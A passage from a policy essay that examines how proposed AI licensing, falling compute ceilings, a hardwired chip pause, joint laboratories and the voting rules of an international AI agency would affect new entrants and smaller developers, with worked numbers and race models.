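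The regulator then approves the model, refuses it or approves it with restrictions. The time this takes matters because, as Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Willison (2026), argues, developers have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts 26 weeks and the review takes 8, the developer loses almost a third of it. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but the challenger has to pay 300 salaries with no other product to sell.

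A licence also carries conditions, which might require the developer to report accidents, accept audits and site visits, and repeat its risk assessment if someone discovers a new capability after release. The regulator can withdraw the licence if the developer breaks them.

A regulator can withdraw a model that the developer runs on its own servers. In 2026 the US government achieved something similar without a licensing law. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. According to Lawfare, up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, so such a ban shuts many engineers out of their own models, though some will have become citizens. But no regulator can withdraw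 an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore be slower to license open-weight releases, which are one of the cheaper ways for a new company to win users.

### Licences to train and licences to release

A licence to release a model resembles the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues think such a licence may not be enough for AI, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. Control at the development stage has precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

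Under a release licence, the challenger has to spend $139 million on chips before it learns whether it may sell the model. If the chance of approval is 80 percent, the average chip cost per approved model rises to about $174 million. An established developer can absorb a refusal more easily than a company that has put a third of its money into one model. Under a training licence, the challenger would learn the decision earlier, but the regulator has to rely heavily on the applicant's record, and the challenger doesn't have one. The challenger might do better if the regulator licensed companies, as with banks, because it would only have to prove itself once.

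Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they want governments to counter this with subsidies and support for smaller organisations. Subsidies can pay for an audit but can't shorten the wait for one. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where other rules seem inadequate, and in 2023 they thought that licensing the models available then could be excessive.

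### Why a compute ceiling has to fall

A compute cap leaves regulators less discretion. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes one cap on the compute used to train a model and another on the compute used to run it, to keep AI from becoming too powerful or operating too fast. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would write both caps into law and build them into the chips. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

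The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has published a stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That would rule out the challenger's planned run, which is a hundred times larger, and the forty-person hospital company's run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, to prevent large changes to open-weight models already in circulation.

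A compute ceiling limits capability only if it keeps pace with better training methods. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a ceiling that starts at C₀ must fall to

C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The table starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and gives the cost of renting enough chips to reach the ceiling at today's price. The threefold rate is close to the tenfold saving every two years that the 2023 survey *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites.

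| Years | Ceiling at threefold a year | Chip rental | Ceiling at sixfold a year | Chip rental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.1 million | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 |

At first the ceiling restricts only companies that can spend $139 million on a training run. Three years later it also restricts anyone who can spend $5 million if it falls threefold a year, or a university department with a good grant if it falls sixfold. The ceiling falls to the hospital company's 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after about 3.6 years at the slower rate and 2.2 years at the faster one.

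The hospital company could still build the same model. After three years of threefold annual improvement, it would need only about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, well under the ceiling. But it can no longer use as much compute as before to train a better model, and it now has to account for its computing to inspectors who previously monitored only the largest companies. A falling ceiling also favours companies with the best secret methods. If an incumbent needs a third of the compute that public methods require, it can build a better model than a newcomer using public methods under the same ceiling.

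Developers can also get round a training cap by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists repeated sampling and longer reasoning among the techniques that can give a model trained below 10²⁵ FLOP the abilities of a frontier model. Aguirre's second cap addresses this, though efficiency gains would erode that cap too. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms to slow these gains, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also suggests that such restrictions may become necessary. They would extend the ban to academic researchers as well as companies with data centres.

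In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Better training methods wouldn't loosen the limit, because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the resources used. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new capabilities could appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they would be.

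A common limit of this kind would be better for newcomers, who could catch up while the leaders waited. But each laboratory uses different data, and further training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity recorded before it. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

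Even if a ceiling falls on schedule, the agreement behind it may weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the supply of compute keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the model's inputs and aren't forecasts.

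The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* gives another reason to set the ceiling low. More capable models speed up the development of their successors, so anyone who cheats from a higher ceiling needs less time to reach dangerous capabilities. But a lower ceiling also restricts more small companies from the start.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, proposed a pause that relies on a new kind of chip. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarise this "hardwired pause" in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run finished models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Operators would register their old chips, show that they weren't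 using them for training, and gradually retire them. Scientists could still use some in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday suggests a pause of perhaps ten years. Holliday says the plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian points out that the chip supply chain is so concentrated that a handful of governments could stop the supply of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also considers a halt to production feasible.

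Taalas, a startup in Toronto, already sells a small version of such a chip. The company etches the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, permanently into silicon, so the card can run only that model, with minor adjustments. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, but AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests. The card shows that the idea can work for a small model, but not that it would work for a frontier model, which is far larger.

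Hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The Closing Window* (2026) says new chips are much easier to track than those that companies have already sold. The pause would therefore be most vulnerable in its first years, when many old chips would remain.

Efficiency gains would make compute limits harder to enforce over time. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Five months on exactly 100,000 chips is about 15 million chip-days. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, matching Astra would take about 560,000 chip-days after three years. After ten years it would take about 254, or roughly a month on one server with eight old chips, which inspectors would not find. *Is a pause enforceable*,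 a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may have a "breakdown point", at which training runs become too small to police.

The proposal has two defences. First, a cheat would gain little by matching Astra, which already exists, and would need many more chips to go well beyond it. Second, progress in training methods would probably slow if researchers couldn't test them in large runs. The proposal acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on how quickly efficiency improves. Ten years seems optimistic to me only because threefold gains would have to slow a great deal for the pause to last that long.

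They also warn that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation limits their market power. If every new chip on sale runs only approved models, the companies that own those models face no new competitors until the pause ends. That may be one reason some analysts, such as Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, distrust the industry's calls for restraint (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

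A government could get much the same effect without new hardware. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. Customers might get cheaper access to existing models, but nobody could train a model to compete with them.

### Joint laboratories

People use "a CERN for AI" to mean two very different things. CERN, which European states founded in 1954, pools money for particle accelerators that no member could easily afford alone. It publishes its results and has no power to stop anyone from building a rival accelerator. An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would add to competition, or at least to the number of places where people could study advanced models.

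Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a joint laboratory in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Member states would fund the laboratory together, share the benefits and ban all other development of advanced AI. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as software that reads X-rays. The proposal doesn't include a way to get governments to agree or to enforce the ban. It resembles the 1946 American plan for an Atomic Development Authority.

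The consortium would probably need to set a compute ceiling above which everyone else is banned from training models. As that ceiling fell, the laboratory's monopoly would extend to models that a startup could afford to train.

### Whether more competitors mean more danger

The safety case for a single laboratory is that developers would not have to race each other. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first circulated in 2013, models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

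If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Losing is therefore as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and as good as winning when e = 0.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Accepting defeat gives it (1 − e)s. It will therefore try to overtake whenever

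s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. The winner's AI is therefore more dangerous when the race is closer and the enmity is greater.

More teams make the race closer. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). If μ and the enmity e are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. A team with no rivals chooses full safety, so the risk disappears. But halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk for five teams to 67 percent, the same reduction as removing three of the teams. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore provide some of the safety of a monopoly without closing the market.

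The result also depends on what the teams know. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough compared with cutting corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The percentages aren't estimates for real companies, because the model assumes that there is a single prize and that enough caution always prevents disaster. The second assumption is why a lone team has zero risk in the model, so that result isn't evidence that a monopoly would be safe.

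Each team in the model also decides only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let G be the rate at which their profits grow when both race. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year once they are ahead of safety, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever when

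λ > (1 − g)G.

With G at 20 percent a year and g at one half, the risk has to exceed about 10 percent a year. At 5 percent, two profit-maximising firms would both prefer the race, even if each could trust the other, because they count their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, and at high enough levels only restraint is stable.

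Competitors can therefore hold back without merging, but a government that cares about the public would want them to do so long before it was in their own interest. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model secrecy reduces the danger. The results differ because firms in the newer model can respond to what they learn. Real developers watch each other constantly, so the newer model seems more reliable on this point.

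### The dangers of a single developer

A monopoly ends the race between developers but requires a great deal of trust in one organisation. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. A single laboratory replacing them would be safer if its own risk were below that level, which is almost five times the risk of each developer.

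It might well be lower. The laboratory could take its time, bring the best safety researchers together and guard one set of models against theft. But it would have no equally capable rival to notice its mistakes. In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face published its account of the attack before OpenAI's alarm went off, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. A secret laboratory with a monopoly would get fewer of these outside corrections. Separate teams within it could use different methods and check each other, though they would share management.

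Five developers provide less protection than five independent ones would, because they hire from the same small group of people and copy each other's methods. A flaw in a popular safety technique could affect all of them. This overlap also means their combined risk may be lower than 9.6 percent, which would make the comparison less favourable to the monopoly.

A joint laboratory could also concentrate too much power. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global machinery needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Banning every other developer would need similar machinery, and whoever controlled it would also have the best AI. I think people are more likely to overlook a less dramatic failure, that the laboratory might be mediocre and no competitor would be allowed to do better.

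### Who each design would exclude

The effects differ for the hospital company, the challenger and today's frontier developers. For licensing, the table assumes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Design | Hospital company (2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Challenger (10²⁶ FLOP) | Today's frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | Needs no licence | Can enter if the regulator approves | Need licences, but can sell older models while they wait |
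| Ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, falling threefold a year | Must cut its compute after 3.6 years | Can train at first, but not a year later | Can't train larger models, but keep those they have |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Can't repeat its training run | Can't train its model | Must stop large training runs |
| Hardwired pause | May struggle to find training chips | Can't train a frontier model | Can sell approved models without new rivals |
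| Joint laboratory without exclusive rights | Might gain access to its models | Faces a public competitor | Face the same competitor |
| Exclusive joint laboratory | Depends on where the ban starts | Can't build advanced AI | Lose the right to build advanced AI |

The hardwired pause seems to favour incumbents more than the exclusive laboratory does, even though the laboratory is the strictest design. An exclusive laboratory would take away their main business, although it would probably need to hire their staff and buy their chips. The pause stops their competitors from catching up and leaves them with a product to sell. Governments could regulate the price of the approved models, or make the owners license them to other sellers. With a licence, a challenger could at least compete on service and price, using somebody else's model.

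## Who would control the agency

Who runs the agency can affect which countries its inspections and licences favour. Control depends first on membership and votes, including any vetoes, but the countries that fund, staff and host the agency also have influence.

### The IAEA's Board of Governors

Every IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, but it normally meets once a year and can only approve the budget or send it back. Most of the power belongs to the 35-member Board of Governors, which proposes the budget, approves safeguards agreements, judges whether states have kept them, and appoints the director general with the conference's approval.

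Each year the outgoing Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives seats on the next Board to the ten member countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and to the most advanced country in any region those ten leave out. This usually fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms. A country with a large nuclear industry can therefore expect to stay on the Board for decades while its neighbours take turns.

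No seat carries a veto, though, and ordinary decisions need only a majority of the votes cast (18 if everybody votes). Russia and China therefore couldn't stop the Board from reporting Iran in September 2026, although each can veto a response in the Security Council. The majority rule also means that the 13 advanced states can't pass anything alone. The budget needs two thirds, so 12 members can block it.

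The rules are hard to change once states have signed them. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge its Board to 43, but two thirds of them have to ratify the amendment, and 25 years later it still hadn't taken effect. But because the IAEA's statute gives seats to the "most advanced" members, a rising country can replace a declining one, whereas the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council.

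### Money, staff and headquarters

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. A member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote, but a large contributor can do more harm to an agency by not paying than the agency can do in return. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying and UNESCO lost 22 percent of its budget.

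An AI agency could be even more vulnerable to one member withholding its money. Suppose it costs $200 million a year and charges its members in proportion to their AI computing power. The United States, with roughly 75 percent of the world's total, would pay $150 million and could close most of the agency by withholding it. The UN caps each member's share of its regular budget at 22 percent. Under the same cap, the United States would pay $44 million. The agency could survive without that money, but the other members would have to pay $106 million more than they would without the cap.

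The IAEA hires mainly for competence, then considers how much each member contributes and how widely the staff are spread around the world. An AI agency that hired this way would favour the countries where frontier developers are based, because relatively few people can test a frontier model and many of them work for the developers or live in those countries. Governments can also object to individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones.

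The host country decides who gets a visa. In 1988 the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. An AI agency would also keep confidential data about developers, so members would want to know whether the host's courts or intelligence services could access the agency's computers.

### Counting votes in an AI agency

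Voting rules that sound reasonable can have very different effects when one country has three quarters of the computing power. The table assumes that all 193 UN members join.

| Rule | What the United States could do alone | What China could do alone | What the other 191 could do together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per state | Nothing | Nothing | Pass or block anything |
| A 35-seat board like the IAEA's | Nothing, but it keeps its seat | Nothing, but it keeps its seat | Win any vote, since they hold 33 seats |
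| Votes in proportion to computing power | Pass or block anything | Nothing | Nothing |
| A majority of states and of computing power | Block anything | Nothing | Block anything, but pass nothing without the United States |
| Named vetoes, as in the Security Council | Block anything | Block anything | Pass only what both accept |

Weighting votes by computing power would make the United States indispensable to any decision and give China almost no power, so China would reject it. Members could require that decisions have the support of countries holding more than 85 percent of computing power, which would let China block them with its 15 percent. But then the United States and China, which together hold 90 percent, could pass rules that everyone else opposed.

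One possible compromise is the voting rule in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which requires some decisions to win a two-thirds majority overall and separate majorities of developed and developing countries. An AI agency could require separate majorities of the states that host frontier developers and the states that don't. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto, because a majority of the hosts would need both. If Britain, France and Canada also counted, those three could outvote the United States and China among the hosts, so governments would argue over the definition of a host.

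### Three models

People have proposed three kinds of institution for overseeing AI, each with a different group in charge. Only the third already exists as a separate intergovernmental organisation.

| | US-led forum | UN institution | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who founds it | The United States and allied governments, at the urging of AI companies | UN member states | China, with 38 founding members including itself |
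| Who votes | Experts and officials would agree on standards, and each government would decide whether to adopt them | Each state has one vote in the General Assembly | Only states can be members |
| What companies may do | Help write the standards and supply the technology | Speak at meetings and advise | Supply technology and take part in projects |
| What members receive | Access to frontier models, under Altman's version | Scientific assessments, a voice in the debate and, if members agree, shared testing | Training, joint research and wider access to AI |

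Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that by November it had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or European Union country was among the first 29.

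The benefits to members are still modest. Xi Jinping, China's president, promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all of them went to the 37 founding members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a discussion in which some participants said the organisation was more about optics than commitments. Some also thought that Chinese developers had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models.

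Still, WAICO offers what many governments want. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue in July, and governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran asked for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing.

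The UN model gives small states the most formal power, but companies also take part. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a commission of about 44 members that includes heads of state and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission has no authority over AI developers. The scientific panel restricts its membership more strictly, allowing no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

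### What the companies proposed in 2026

OpenAI's plan changed several times during the year. In May, as Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi, Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, said it would support a US-led body that included China. He compared the body to the IAEA, but no country leads the IAEA, and only the first of its six directors general was American. Lehane suggested building the new body by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, with safety institutes abroad. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept China's participation.

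On 17 June Altman joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Évian, in France. He asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the forum would be for "democratic countries", which would exclude China. He hoped its standards would help secure continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Access mattered to the other leaders because the US government had just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The Board coordinates financial regulators but has no legal power over them, and China is a member.

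Altman also told the G7 that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He was calling for governments to take charge of companies like his, but the phrase leaves out billions of people elsewhere who will also live with the technology.

The leaders of two rival companies also wanted the United States in charge. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei asked for structured access to frontier models and for limits on the chip trade that would exclude China, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). He also wanted countries to cooperate on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. By September, however, he was proposing narrow agreements at the Security Council that every country, including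 China, could support.

Altman's article in the *Financial Times* on 1 July added access to AI as an incentive to join. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as proposing a forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman said the forum could also govern the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race. He argued that no single country should dominate AI, but he wanted the United States to lead the forum.

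OpenAI's paper of 21 September was more cautious. It proposed that CAISI and national industry bodies develop technical standards with a network of safety institutes in ten countries, from Australia to Kenya. China was not on the list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the standards would cover three areas:

- how to measure progress towards AI that builds its own successors, and how much of a company's research is already automatic
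- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents

OpenAI stressed that these "would not be licenses" and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. It also said they should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. The company had thus dropped the licences Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, which were the part of its plan that most clearly threatened small competitors. Its June blueprint for American law was similar, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but could not block a release.

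### Access in return for following the rules

Altman's offer resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members give up nuclear weapons and may share in peaceful nuclear technology. In practice, the countries that had the technology kept control over who got it. In the 1970s they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their exports. In 2008 the United States, a powerful supplier, persuaded the group to waive its rules so that India could import peaceful nuclear technology, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

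An AI forum would have the same problem unless someone other than the supplier decided who had followed the rules. Supply can also stop for reasons unrelated to a customer's conduct. The June order cut off America's allies along with everyone else, and no breach by an ally had prompted it. Anthropic said it did not think the restrictions were warranted. Macron thought it was good that American officials took the danger seriously, but called the move "strictly nationalist".

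The offer could give a country excellent AI services without bringing it closer to having a frontier developer of its own. A customer can send questions to a model on a company's servers without seeing its parameters, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's usual terms forbid customers to use the output to develop competing models.

Some invented numbers show how dependence grows. A country saves $600 million a year by using an American model instead of a more expensive alternative, but would lose $4 billion if access suddenly stopped. Relying on the model is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 15 percent (600/4,000). Several years later, hospitals, banks and ministries have built their work around the model. A sudden cut-off would now cost $12 billion, so the chance has to be below 5 percent. Leaving voluntarily has also become expensive, so the supplier can raise its prices somewhat,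 or the American government can ask for some diplomatic favours, and the country will still be better off staying.

Entrenchment can also occur between countries, when the states that host the leading developers set the rules and control the supply, and other states build their economies around the products and find them harder to give up each year. This doesn't require a licence or even a formal agency. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit, and many wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Tanner and colleagues also report that several firms were turning to Chinese models, or using them alongside American ones, where American models were less accessible or affordable.

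Chips create the same dependence. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, but a Malaysian cloud company now faces a licensing process that an American competitor in Malaysia avoids.

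Countries that download China's open-weight models can't be cut off the way Anthropic's foreign customers were, but they would still depend on Chinese developers for better versions. Tanner and colleagues note that Chinese companies have become less consistently open under commercial pressure and now release some models in stages.

The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which is a useful precedent for making access more reliable. A member in good standing can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for political or other unusual reasons. An AI agency could similarly own enough chips to run a licensed model for members, under a contract that neither the developer nor its government could cancel at will. The United States would have to agree to this in advance, and a stored model would soon fall behind the most advanced models.

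### Replies to the companies

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, would accept the companies' proposal with two changes. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he says governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be binding. The standards would also cover competition. For example, companies that control models and computing power might have to let other developers connect to them, and auditors would check that they did.

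Wheeler's competition rules are the best part of his plan, because they would help newcomers directly. He cites the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as bodies that set standards their members then enforce. (Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974, though he dates it to the 2008 financial crisis.) But enforcement would make it even more important who writes the standards, and Wheeler addresses his plan to the G7 governments. A developing country without a seat could lose market access under rules it had no part in writing.

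Chesterman and Hall's proposed global agency would give such countries a seat. But the agency would need access to the models, and an American developer could refuse.

The US government rejects global AI regulation altogether. Trump repeated this on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government doesn't license frontier models at home either. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give officials up to 30 days of access before a release. But the United States is willing to lead smaller groups, such as Pax Silica. A forum that set voluntary standards under American leadership would fit this policy much better than an agency in which other countries could outvote the United States.

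### The United States and China

China officially wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but it is also building WAICO and negotiating directly with the United States. In October it invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo. In November its ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States as well, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States seems very unlikely to accept. Some smaller states have avoided choosing sides, most visibly Kazakhstan, which helped to found WAICO, joined Pax Silica and signed the Call for Control.

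The direct talks have made some progress. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December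 at the G20 summit in Miami.

Before the US-China incident channel can be useful, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

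A deal between the two leaders could reduce the danger of a race faster than a global agency could, but it would entrench both if they also decided privately who could get the chips.

### An agency without the leading countries

The United States and China would be least able to dominate an agency if they didn't belong to it, but the agency would then control very little. Its members would account for about 10 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and its inspectors would have no right to enter the sites where most frontier models are trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead build their draft treaty for MIRI around a coalition led by the two countries.

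The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging precedent for an AI agency made up of countries without leading AI developers. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. It may strengthen the moral case against these weapons, but it hasn't led to the removal of any warheads. The AI agency would have a little more leverage because its members could restrict access to their markets, and it could run a shared testing service if developers cooperated.

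The leading countries therefore need a reason to join, and the other countries need protection from them once they do. Guaranteed seats without vetoes, as at the IAEA, would give the United States and China a lasting voice while letting a majority outvote them. If every country that passed inspection got access automatically, suppliers could not grant it as a favour. The United States would have to give up the freedom to cut off supply, which it used in June and November, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

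## How compliance costs and thresholds affect smaller developers

The entrenchment argument rests largely on fixed costs. A developer has to write the risk framework, run the tests, pay the auditor and answer the regulator. If this came to a hypothetical $10 million a year, a developer with ten thousand users would pay as much as one with a billion.

| $10 million a year compared with | Share |
| --- | --- |
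| Revenue of $50 million | 20% |
| Revenue of $500 million | 2% |
| Revenue of $50 billion | 0.02% |
| A $20 million training run | 50% |
| A $500 million training run | 2% |

The smallest of these firms would need a profit margin above 20 percent to break even after paying, while the largest takes in $10 million in less than two hours.

Large companies would pay more than small ones because they have more models to test. This would narrow the gap in compliance costs as a share of revenue, but not close it. If compliance cost $4 million plus 0.5 percent of revenue, a firm with $50 million in revenue would pay 8.5 percent of its revenue, and a firm with $50 billion would pay about 0.51 percent.

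The published estimates are mostly below $10 million and not very reliable. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate, made when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that compliance would cost up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense. It also cites a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of system, which would use up a large part of the hospital company's $1 million yearly profit. The American think tank AEI (2025) had four language models estimate the cost of a Californian bill on automated decisions, with results of $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. But AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". None of these figures is for the audit of a frontier model, which requires rarer skills and would probably cost more.

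### Raising rivals' costs

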